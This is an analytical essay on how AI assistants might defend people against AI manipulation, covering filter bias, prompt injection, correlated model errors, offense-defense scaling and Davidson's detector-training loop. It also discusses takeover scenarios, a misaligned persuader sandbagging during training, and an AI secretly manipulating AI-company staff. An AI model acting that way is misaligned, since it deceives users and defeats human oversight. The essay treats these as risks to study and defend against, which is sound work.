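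No one has documented a case like this. The evidence so far concerns how models talk to people. Google DeepMind's model sometimes made manipulative moves without being asked to, and *CogManip* (2026) scores recent models on 15 manipulative strategies. But a filter could do harm by leaving things out, which a test of what a model writes would miss. Detecting this would require comparing the messages the filter received with what it passed on.

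Flattery is a less dramatic and probably more common kind of misalignment. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which discusses AI companions that follow a person through daily life, points out that flattery can look like empathy, because an agent may agree with its user to seem supportive or keep her engaged. A flattering filter would be good at stopping attacks on the user's opinions but poor at stopping manipulation that agreed with them.

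### A defender that serves its owner

An AI can do exactly what its developers intend and still fail its user if the developers want something different from what the user wants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers treated the chatbot as a helper while it steered most of them to sponsored books. An assistant may be able to steer shoppers without even praising a product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes one that asks shoppers only about the features on which the sponsor's product does well. Its recommendation follows honestly from their answers, but those answers omit what they care about most. In the paper's simulation, which involved no real shoppers, a mild instruction to favor the sponsor had no effect, so this kind of bias may require deliberate direction.

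Governments also influence what models write. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, cites Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". It also notes that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) cites research in which models developed in China refused politically sensitive requests substantially more often than models from elsewhere. A user can see when a model refuses a request, but she would not see a filter built on the same model drop a news story for the same reason.

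A neutral assistant can also pick up bias from the sources it consults. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by the Grok model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Grokipedia's account of an Ohio abortion law with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor signed the law, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text gave Grokipedia's sentence a probability near 100% of supporting conservatives and Wikipedia's a probability near zero. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. A person reading a filter's summary may never learn which encyclopedia the filter relied on.

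### A defender that an attacker can fool

A filter has to read material from people its user has no reason to trust. Language models sometimes treat text they are supposed to examine as instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of AI agents that manage people's privacy, mentions a coding assistant that treated a customer's support ticket as commands and disclosed confidential data. Some participants worried that a privacy agent would become a "single point of failure", because one mistake could spread across all their accounts.

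Kokotajlo suggested that AIs may be easier to attack than humans in one respect, because someone with a copy of an AI can run huge numbers of experiments on it, which nobody can do with a person. A filter's user is therefore safe only if both she and her filter are hard to fool, or if the filter's mistakes leave her able to judge for herself. If a fooled filter only lets a bad message through, she is about as exposed as without it, apart from any false confidence it gives her. If it endorses the message or hides a correction, she is worse off. An endorsement may matter a great deal, as it seemed to in the Japanese experiment when the doubting chatbot gave in.

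### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose a million people each have a filter that misses 5% of manipulative messages. If the filters are unrelated, any one message gets past about 50,000 of them, and sending it again reaches the same 50,000 people. If the filters are all copies of one filter, one message in 20 reaches everyone and the rest reach nobody. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but when the filters are identical, an attacker who finds out which message got through can keep sending everyone messages like it, and the 5% figure no longer describes anyone's risk.

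Shared flaws also make second opinions less useful. If three checkers each miss 5% of manipulative messages and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about one manipulative message in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Three identical checkers will all miss one in 20. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for people who apply to several banks or employers that use the same model. Trying another place helps them much less than they would expect, so the paper measures how likely all the models are to fail together instead of how often each one fails.

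Real models fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this correlation into the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

effective number = number of agents ÷ (1 + (number of agents − 1) × correlation)

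Agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agents running on different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of agents would be worth only 2.5.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found still higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that companies train their models on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways. Forecasts probably exaggerate the problem, though, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong even if they share no flaw.

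*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fairer measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies give the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. None of these studies tested manipulation detectors, so how much detectors' mistakes overlap is unknown.

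### What independent checks cost

Defenders can combine several AI systems instead of relying on one, add detectors that each do only one job, and have people inspect a sample of what the filter does.

Several systems cost more to run than one, and each needs access to the user's messages, which gives thieves more places to steal them from. They may also raise more false alarms. If three unrelated checkers each wrongly flag 5% of honest messages, and the filter blocks any message that at least one of them flags, it will block about 14% of honest messages. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces this to under 1%, but then about one manipulative message in 140 gets through instead of one in 8,000. These figures assume that the checkers make their mistakes independently. Buying them from three companies doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to test whether they fail on the same messages.

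Narrow detectors are inexpensive and hard to corrupt. A program that only looks up whether a charity is registered has no political bias, and an attacker can't persuade it to change its result. It would have caught the invented charities in the Google DeepMind study, but not the misleading rent figure. A user would need many such programs, and some kinds of manipulation, such as an apparent friend gradually changing the user's beliefs, may never be simple enough for them to detect.

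Human checks are much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If a filter mishandles 1% of messages, a person has to inspect about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, which takes five hours at a minute each. Users of identical filters could divide this work. But random checks would almost certainly miss a misaligned filter that deceived one politician about one aide. People also have to read the raw messages and understand them well enough to recognize a mistake. By the end of Christiano's story they can't, and their most skeptical AI auditors always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand.

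*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that rival AIs could expose each other's lies only if they had a reason to do so and access to the relevant information. It also argues that people who distrust their AIs will work more slowly and lose out to those who don't. This pressure to trust AIs is weakest for rare, important decisions, where a day's delay does little harm compared with a serious mistake. Independent checks therefore make more sense for a government appointment than for every email.

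### When an assistant strengthens the baseline

The protection rate doesn't show whether a person is better off with an assistant, because the comparison with control groups removes any change the assistant itself causes. Suppose a filter cuts outside persuaders' effect on its user from 13 points to 5.2, all of it toward views she wouldn't endorse if she were well informed. If the filter's choice of news moves her another 4 points in the same direction, the total is 9.2 points, and she is still better off with the filter. She would be better off without it if its own influence exceeded the 7.8 points it blocks.

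An assistant is most likely to strengthen the baseline when it is about as capable as the attacker, its owner gains nothing from the user's decision, and the user can open the original message at any time. Outsiders should also be able to compare what the filter receives with what it shows. Under these conditions, a filter can make many mistakes and still be useful, because the user or someone else has a chance to catch them.

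A defending AI is likely to weaken a person's baseline defenses when it is her only source of information and its owner, or an attacker who has fooled it, wants to influence her. The effect also depends on which other defenses she gives up. Someone who used to read two newspapers and argue with her sister, and now reads only her assistant's summaries, has replaced several partly independent defenses with one. Similarly, if an election office uses one model to filter its mail, brief its staff and audit their decisions, a message that exploits a flaw in that model may pass all three checks.

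## How attack and defense change as both sides get better AI

So far, each experiment has tested one version of a persuader against one version of a defense. Both will improve, often thanks to the same new model, which scammers can use to write better messages and detector builders can use to analyze them better. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI technology mostly favors neither side inherently, but that attackers often have the easier job because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Even if that is true today, it may not stay true as models improve.

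### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent the attack. Military scholars often express it as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that a single ratio assumes the attacker would need exactly $6 million to defeat a defender who spent $2 million. They ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more.

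Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can walk around it. They suggest that France had this problem in 1940. Its fortifications didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap.

Their model of computer attacks makes the idea exact. A program contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the two sides search independently and neither finds more than N, then on average:

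usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose there are 10 flaws. If each side finds 2, the attacker finds an average of 1.6 that the defender missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds 5, then falls to 1.6 if each finds 8 and to zero if each finds all 10. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they tend to find different flaws, but later helps the defender, because he misses so few. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can mass troops at a weak point until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

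They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. A full defense at any one point must stop the attack there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. With less investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must succeed only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. A warship can't fire unlimited interceptors at once because they would get in each other's way, and each one might miss. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, about ten times as many of the attacker's get through, so growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker.

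### Applying the model to manipulation

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that trick people, such as phishing, for future work. One way to extend their model is to replace software flaws with manipulation techniques. The attacker's AI searches for techniques that work on people, and the defender's AI searches for the same techniques so that it can recognize them.

The first condition is the doubtful one. Repairing a software flaw removes it, but recognizing a manipulation technique may only weaken it, as it did for the travelers who noticed that a chatbot was claiming human memories and followed its suggestions anyway. If recognizing a technique removes a share p of its influence, the formula becomes:

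remaining influence = A × (1 − p × D ÷ N)

The table applies this to 100 equally powerful techniques. The unit is the influence of one technique that nobody has learned to recognize.

| Techniques each side has found | Recognition removes all influence | Recognition removes 80% | Recognition removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 30 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

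When recognition removes 80% of a technique's influence, the attacker's position still gets worse eventually, but it never falls to zero. At 50% or less, every advance shared by both sides helps the attacker. Existing results fall on both sides of 50%. The political warnings removed about 48.1% of attitude change, and the alerts tested by Smith and colleagues removed 78%. Neither figure comes from a persuader trained against the defense. The extension is also crude, because a manipulator with twice as many techniques wouldn't necessarily move anyone twice as far.

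It also assumes that the list of techniques is finite. People's basic weaknesses may well be finite, since con artists have long relied on flattery, fear and urgency. But a technique can depend on the topic, the relationship and the individual, and a new generation of AI may find techniques that no earlier model could use. Programmers likewise keep adding flaws to software, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

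More encouragingly, they also find that the defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws, because he then repairs more of the ones the attacker has found. Attackers and defenders who use similar models to search for manipulation techniques may well find similar ones. That overlap would help defenders, although flaws shared among the defending AIs are still dangerous.

Sending manipulative messages in bulk looks more like the missile case. A filter that stops 90% of them lets through 100,000 out of a million, and a million out of ten million. But the reader's time limits the attacker, since someone who reads 50 messages a day can't read 500 just because the attacker has sent more.

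### People can't be patched, but they can hang up

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every copy of the program, but each person has to learn about a trick separately, and may forget it or not recognize it in a new setting. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues more broadly that many kinds of AI misuse are harder and more expensive to defend against than software flaws, because they interfere with social systems that are complex and slow to change.

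Developers can strengthen part of an assisted target's defense overnight by updating the manipulation detector on her phone. The benefit depends on whether she acts on its warnings, and people get better at that much more slowly than the software improves.

People can also defend themselves by ignoring strangers, as Christiano proposed, hanging up on them, or waiting a week before deciding. Computers mostly lack this defense, since a public web server, for example, has to answer requests from strangers to do its job. An organization can turn the defense into a rule, such as refusing to transfer money based on a phone call alone. Such a rule works equally well against a clumsy scammer and a brilliant one, so it doesn't need to improve as AI does.

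A voter who refuses to read any political messages from strangers is safe from manipulation by them but also misses their good arguments. Journalists, judges and auditors of AI systems can't refuse, because their work requires reading what others send them, and for them the quality of the arguments matters a great deal.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Whether better arguments help or harm these people depends on whether persuasion is asymmetric, working much better for truths than for falsehoods.

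Suppose an honest conversation moves someone 12 points toward the truth, a dishonest one moves her 12 points away, and the effects simply add up. If she has one of each, they cancel out. If manipulators hold three conversations with her for every honest one, she ends up 24 points further from the truth, and if better AI doubles the power of both sides, 48 points. When honest and dishonest persuasion are equally effective, better AI on both sides magnifies any advantage one side already has in money, access or time. If a dishonest conversation moved her only 4 points, manipulators would need three to cancel one honest conversation.

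In the most direct test so far, AI arguing for conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much as AI arguing against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against them, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o had about the same effects, so its safeguards made little difference.

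In the experiment without safeguards, the truth produced more large shifts in belief, an advantage that the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

After the dishonest conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversations. In the last of the four experiments, corrections after honest conversations left the effect of those conversations in place. So the truth did better once both kinds of conversation had been checked. But few real corrections have all the advantages these had: they came immediately, the researchers vouched for them, and the dishonest AI had no chance to reply.

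The share of people who said they would publicly post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with each of the four models tested, and none of the increases was clearly more than chance. These were mock posts, but if people behave similarly in real life, a manipulator who persuades them in private won't necessarily get them to spread the message.

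Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a somewhat larger advantage for advisors who argued for the right answer. People answered reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when its answer was right and 63% when it was wrong. Human advisors persuaded them 65% and 33% of the time. Being right seems to have helped the humans more, by 32 percentage points compared with 15 for GPT-5, but this difference could be chance. It would be bad news if it meant that skilled persuaders depend less on being right.

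In another of their experiments, people who got no feedback on their answers accepted 81% of the AI's true answers and 48% of its false ones when they could discuss them. When the AI only announced an answer, they accepted 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. Discussion apparently helped people tell true answers from false ones. Physics and probability puzzles may be especially suited to this because people can follow the reasoning and check it, whereas someone discussing a conspiracy theory usually has to take the other side's facts on trust.

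That would explain why the truth did better with puzzles than with conspiracies, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, an AI fact-checker or advisor that lets people check more things may give the truth an advantage on subjects where truth and falsehood would otherwise be equally persuasive.

Telling people the correct answer after each discussion with an AI also protects them from one that lies constantly, but it can help one that tells the truth until a lie becomes worth telling. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that tested this feedback, the AI always argued for a wrong answer on the last question. Among people who had received feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if its earlier advice had all been right and 21% if it had all been wrong. Among people who had received no feedback, the accuracy of its earlier advice made little difference.

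### Training a detector against a persuader

If persuasion isn't asymmetric enough already, developers could try to make it more so. Tom Davidson proposed doing this with a training loop in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (May 2023), and credited many of the ideas to the AI researcher Carl Shulman.

The loop begins with developers training an AI persuader, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. The persuader earns a reward whenever it succeeds, whether or not the statement is true, so it learns to manipulate people if manipulation works.

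A second AI, the analyser, then reads the conversations and describes the techniques the persuader used. Each description must be clear enough that a person with time and some help from simpler AIs can check whether a text uses the technique. A technique might be as simple as an appeal to emotion or as subtle as changing a word's meaning halfway through an argument. Davidson would reward the analyser for ideas that make sense to human reviewers rather than for descriptions that succeed in manipulating someone, because he thinks this is probably safer.

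Developers use the descriptions to train a third AI, the detector, solely to recognize the techniques. People check a random sample of its decisions. The persuader then tries to persuade people who have the detector's help, and since the detector flags its old techniques, it has to find new ones. The analyser describes those, developers train the detector to recognize them, and the cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding new techniques.

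Finally, the developers release the detector but not the persuader, and they repeat the process with each new generation of AI. The public then gets chatbots that were never trained to manipulate people, along with a detector that has already been exposed to what such training produces.

The detector can also show how strongly a technique suggests dishonesty. For example, it might show that AIs in similar conversations used the technique three times as often when lying as when telling the truth. If one in ten arguments on this subject is deceptive, the warning raises the chance that this one is deceptive from 10% to 25%, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

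### Where the loop should settle

Davidson argues that the loop should push the persuader toward honest methods. Suppose the persuader sometimes defends a true statement with an asymmetric technique, such as a deduction that the listener can follow step by step. The detector will learn to treat such techniques as a sign of truth. They will then help the persuader win when it defends a true statement, so it will have an incentive to use them whenever it can. The detector will also learn to treat symmetric techniques as warning signs, so the persuader will have less incentive to use them.

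A persuader defending a false statement can't use honest techniques, so it has to fake them. The outcome then depends on whether its imitations improve faster than the detector's ability to recognize them.

Davidson argues that a persuader rewarded only for the current conversation has no reason to avoid honest techniques when it is right. Avoiding them could keep the detector from learning what honesty looks like and so make later lies easier to get away with, but the persuader would be giving up a win now for an easier win later.

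This seems right for an AI that cares only about its reward, and Davidson says he is setting other cases aside. A misaligned AI with longer-term plans might deliberately perform badly during training and save its best technique for later. Davidson lists this among the proposal's weaknesses.

The argument also doesn't show whether imitations would beat detectors. Unaided people tend to treat many specific facts as a sign of knowledge, and imitating that sign already works well on them. When Costello and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro argue for conspiracy theories, belief rose by 16.1 points even though an AI fact-checker rated 88.6% of its claims false. A detector that looked up the claims would easily catch this.

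If the target's AI caught false claims, the manipulator would have to mislead people with true facts. Costello and colleagues tested something close to this by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them barely changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. Checking individual facts therefore gives the truth an advantage, but a manipulator who chooses facts carefully can still mislead people.

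Davidson accepts that his detector would miss some manipulation. For example, an AI could damage a group's reputation by never mentioning anything good about it, and no single message would contain a technique to detect. He suggests comparing what an AI writes about different groups across many conversations. He also doubts that the loop would work for an AI far more intelligent than people, because people might not understand its techniques even with an explanation. He guesses that the loop might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than those they could supervise without it.

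The loop also needs statements whose truth the developers already know. In the comments, Wei Dai raised the same objection about philosophy that he made to Barnes's essay. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, hoped that reasoning habits that work on checkable questions would carry over to other questions. Dai thought this might help, but he suspected that philosophy partly relies on a different kind of thinking. The same problem would affect many moral and political questions.

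### A defense that produces better manipulation

Roger Dearnaley raised a more basic objection in the comments. If the loop works, it gives its owners techniques that reliably deceive people, and he had trouble thinking of anyone he would trust with them. He compared the work to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and suggested that it might be best to record how easy the techniques were to find and then destroy them. Even if the detector works, the techniques stay dangerous until everyone has the detector.

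To reduce the risk of leaks, Davidson's plan keeps the persuader in a secure environment. But the detector also contains information about manipulation techniques. An attacker with a copy could run thousands of draft messages through it and send only those that pass. Developers could make this harder by running the detector on their own servers and watching for users who test large numbers of similar messages.

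Another commenter, David Johnston, asked whether anyone would have developed the techniques without the research. He thought people might have developed those for large-scale persuasion, because it is so useful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have since published their reward-model method, which supports his view, and advertisers have obvious reasons to develop similar methods in private. The loop adds much more danger when it finds a rare technique that would otherwise have stayed unknown for years than when it finds one that others will soon find anyway, which adds little.

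*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but tentatively predicts that openness about AI will favor attackers more than openness about software does. The same may be true of manipulation, because a published software flaw may be fixed within days, while a published way of deceiving people could work for as long as most of them lack protection. The case for running the loop is therefore strongest when its owners can distribute the detector quickly and keep the techniques secret.

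### Protection that reaches only some people

A good detector does nothing for people who don't have it. Let E be the effect of an influence attempt on unaided people, a the share of people who have a defense, and p its protection rate. Protected people move by E(1 − p) and everyone else moves by E, so the average effect is:

average effect = a × E(1 − p) + (1 − a) × E = E(1 − ap)

In the political experiments, unwarned people moved an average of 8.42 points. If 40% of people had a defense with a protection rate of 48.1%, which removes nearly half of the effect on its users, the population average would fall by only 19%, to 8.42 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.481), or about 6.8 points.

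The formula assumes that the attacker reaches protected and unprotected people in proportion to their numbers. But attackers can often choose their targets, which Lohn (2025) lists among their advantages in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, though he finds no single answer to whether AI favors offense or defense across every kind of computer attack. Suppose a manipulator targets a town of a million people, 400,000 of whom have the defense. If he can hold 100,000 conversations and can tell who is protected, he will talk only to unprotected people and move each of them the full 8.42 points. If he can hold 800,000, he has to include 200,000 protected people, and his average falls to about 7.4 points. It falls to 6.8 only if he talks to everyone.

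A manipulator could look for people without AI help by starting many conversations and dropping those in which people begin asking awkward questions, or by guessing from age, language or income. Corsi and colleagues point out that people with poor internet access, little technical knowledge or a language that AI systems handle badly may be unable to use AI to defend themselves.

Protection may also go to the people who need it least. Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI frequently were harder to persuade, and frequent users are probably among the first to install a detector. Suppose half of the population would move 12 points without help and the other half 4.84, for the same average of 8.42. If the protected 40% all come from the half that is harder to persuade, the average falls only to about 7.5 points.

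Choosing targets helps a manipulator who needs a certain number of people and doesn't care who they are, such as a scammer. It helps much less when he needs one particular person. Someone who wants to influence an election official can't substitute a stranger who has no detector, so his success depends on that official's protection rather than the population average. Defenders can therefore focus on a few hundred important decision-makers, whom they can protect long before they can protect a few hundred million voters.

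Companies can also install defenses for their customers. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how banks already use AI to flag fraudulent payments and large email providers use it to catch phishing. Such defenses can work without the customer knowing about them. If a messaging company gave 95% of its users a detector with a protection rate of 48.1%, the average effect would fall to about 4.6 points, and a manipulator looking for unprotected people would find only one user in twenty.

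The number of people who use chatbots is a poor guide to how many are protected now. Jones and colleagues cite research finding that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, mostly to ask for information or practical guidance. These people could ask it about a suspicious message, but a tool counts toward *a* in the formula only if they use it while someone is trying to influence them. Using it for other things doesn't show that they would.

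### Who gets the better model first

Timing matters as well as adoption. Davidson's plan relies on the developer training a detector on a new model's manipulation techniques before anyone outside has the model. He acknowledges that this may take too long, because the best version of the loop needs experiments with real people, and a careful company only three months ahead of its competitors may not have time for them.

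The time a defense takes to spread can matter more than the time it takes to build. Suppose a company finishes a new model in January, spends three months training a detector, and releases both in April. In October, another developer publishes an equally capable open model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. If the detector takes a year to reach most people, then for six months manipulators have the new abilities and most of their targets have no matching defense. If the open model had appeared in January, the gap would have lasted fifteen months.

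A company's safeguards can protect people from manipulation only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives, because a manipulator needs just one capable model that cooperates. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. The cooperating model may not need to be the newest or largest, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed by training one small enough to run on a laptop.

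Open models also help defenders, who can inspect them, adapt them and run them without sending private messages to a company. But defenders usually have more to do before they benefit. A scammer can use a new model the day he downloads it, while a bank has to test a new detector, measure its false alarms and train its staff.

A delay in defense does more harm when people can't undo what they did in the meantime. The effect of a single conversation on attitudes mostly wears off within months, and Costello and colleagues' corrections reversed newly formed beliefs. A late defense can still do some good in these cases, but it can't take back a vote or, usually, recover money sent to a scammer.

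If the manipulator is a misaligned AI, the developer's head start may not help at all. The company's employees have access to the AI before anyone else, so they are its first possible targets. Davidson gives the example of a chatbot that subtly encourages people at AI companies to race against a competitor or to believe that their safety measures are good enough. Protecting the public after release would be too late to stop this, so the company would need a detector before its own staff start relying on the new model. Any detector available by then would have been trained on earlier models or on early versions of the new one.

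## Whether assisted defenders defeat a claim of decisive strategic advantage

An AI that is good at manipulating people might get votes, money or passwords, but that is far short of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for complete world domination. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, as *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, an AI gets better at improving itself until it drives its own progress. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control before it acts openly. Manipulation would probably matter most in the secret stage, when people could still shut the AI down.

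An argument that relies on manipulation alone would go like this:

1. The AI persuades people far better than any human can.
2. Persuasion brings it allies and resources.
3. Its opponents can neither match what it does nor stop it.
4. So it gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Experiments on unaided people support only the first claim. Giving targets AI help weakens that claim, though the manipulating AI may still be the better persuader. The claim about allies and resources hardly changes, since a general who joins the manipulating AI's side is equally useful to it whether or not he had an AI advisor. The claim about opponents changes most, because opponents with comparable AI can run their own campaigns, expose the manipulator's, and find out who is working for it.

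How much the AI would need to gain is also disputed. One estimate discussed under Katja Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter thought this was too strict, because controlling something much smaller than the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano replied that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to start seizing other people's. Manipulation could get an AI around both problems if it won over the few people who command the armies or order the seizures.

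### Drexler's prepared world

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to takeover, even by superintelligent AIs that don't share human values. He distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from superpowers, which Bostrom defines relative to what everyone else can do. An AI that beats champion debaters at changing minds may have a supercapability, but it gives no campaign, ministry or newspaper a superpower if they can all run one just as good.

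Drexler expects defenders to have comparable AI because developers mostly build services, which are systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He thinks these services can become superhuman before anyone builds a general agent with goals of its own. The rest of the world would then have far more combined AI capacity than such an agent, and people could use many other systems of similar ability to keep it in check.

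He also describes a way to prepare, in which some AI systems would invent attacks in simulations while others designed defenses. The simulations would give attackers the benefit of the doubt about what was possible and give defenders far more resources. Defenders would install the resulting defenses before they needed them. They would then monitor what untrustworthy actors were physically able to do, and use enough force or restriction to block any threat.

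This plan protects people against physical attack. Drexler explicitly sets aside "thorny, path-dependent questions of human perceptions, preferences, objectives", which are what a manipulator targets. An AI that couldn't get past a country's air defenses might still persuade a minister to switch them off. Drexler points out that some operating systems come with mathematical proofs of their security, but nobody can prove that a person will resist manipulation. Davidson's training loop is roughly Drexler's design competition applied to persuasion. The best version of the loop requires experiments on real people, because nobody can simulate a person as reliably as a missile.

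Defenders may not have comparable AI. Drexler acknowledges that using AI to speed up AI research could open a wide gap between the leading developer and the next one. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano said a company might go from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if the kind of resource it held suddenly became the one that mattered. He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people anticipated it.

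Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on preparation. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he accepts that dangerous superintelligent agents might appear fairly easily even if his model is right, and that nobody may be able to prevent this. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows, but someone still has to do this in time.

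*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that time may be short because AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would think and meet no faster than they do now. If the twentieth century had run at ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been much riskier. AI advisors could help, but people would still have to read the advice, and parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules.

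This pressure would help manipulators, because waiting is one of the best defenses against them. If the world moved ten times as fast, a ministry that takes a week to consider unusual requests would miss as much in that week as it now misses in ten weeks. It would be tempted to drop the waiting period when it most needed it. The paper recommends bringing AI tools for collective decisions into wide use before the acceleration begins, and making sure that many countries and organizations keep access to the most capable models.

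### Humans with AI tools

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, objected to treating a takeover as a chess match between an AI and unaided humans, because outside chess people use every tool they have, including AI. They distinguish short-term AI, which makes things that people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues strategies that take years to pay off. They think the realistic contest is between long-term AI and humans who have short-term AI.

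They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisors, the other staffed entirely by AI. They doubt the second firm would have much of an advantage, because the world is chaotic. Beyond some point in the future, even a brilliant planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

They cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends less on raw intelligence than other professions do. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about superintelligence because it compares people within a narrow range of ability, and an AI might be far outside that range.

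Barak and Edelman are skeptical about social manipulation, pointing out that a person's much greater intelligence is of limited use in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But a dog can't follow an argument, and a clever persuader has more ways to influence an adult who can. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI persuades unaided people more than even the best human persuaders do, so greater skill still helps beyond the human level.

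Barak and Edelman's own distinction suggests that AI will be good at manipulation. A persuasive message is a short-term product, because researchers can measure its effect within minutes and train a model on the result, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did with their reward model. Researchers can also test and train a manipulation detector quickly, at least where people know the right answers. So the argument gives a fairly good reason to expect people to have tools about as good as the AI's, both for persuading others and for protecting themselves.

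### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano offered a more general reason to think that humans could keep up. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of influence. An unaligned AI is one that doesn't share human goals. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so their influence has to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later how to use it.

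Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1% each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, symmetry suggests that each should end up with as much as the AI, which leaves humans with 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. It works best for money, since a group's AI can invest exactly as the unaligned AI would and pay the profits into the group's account.

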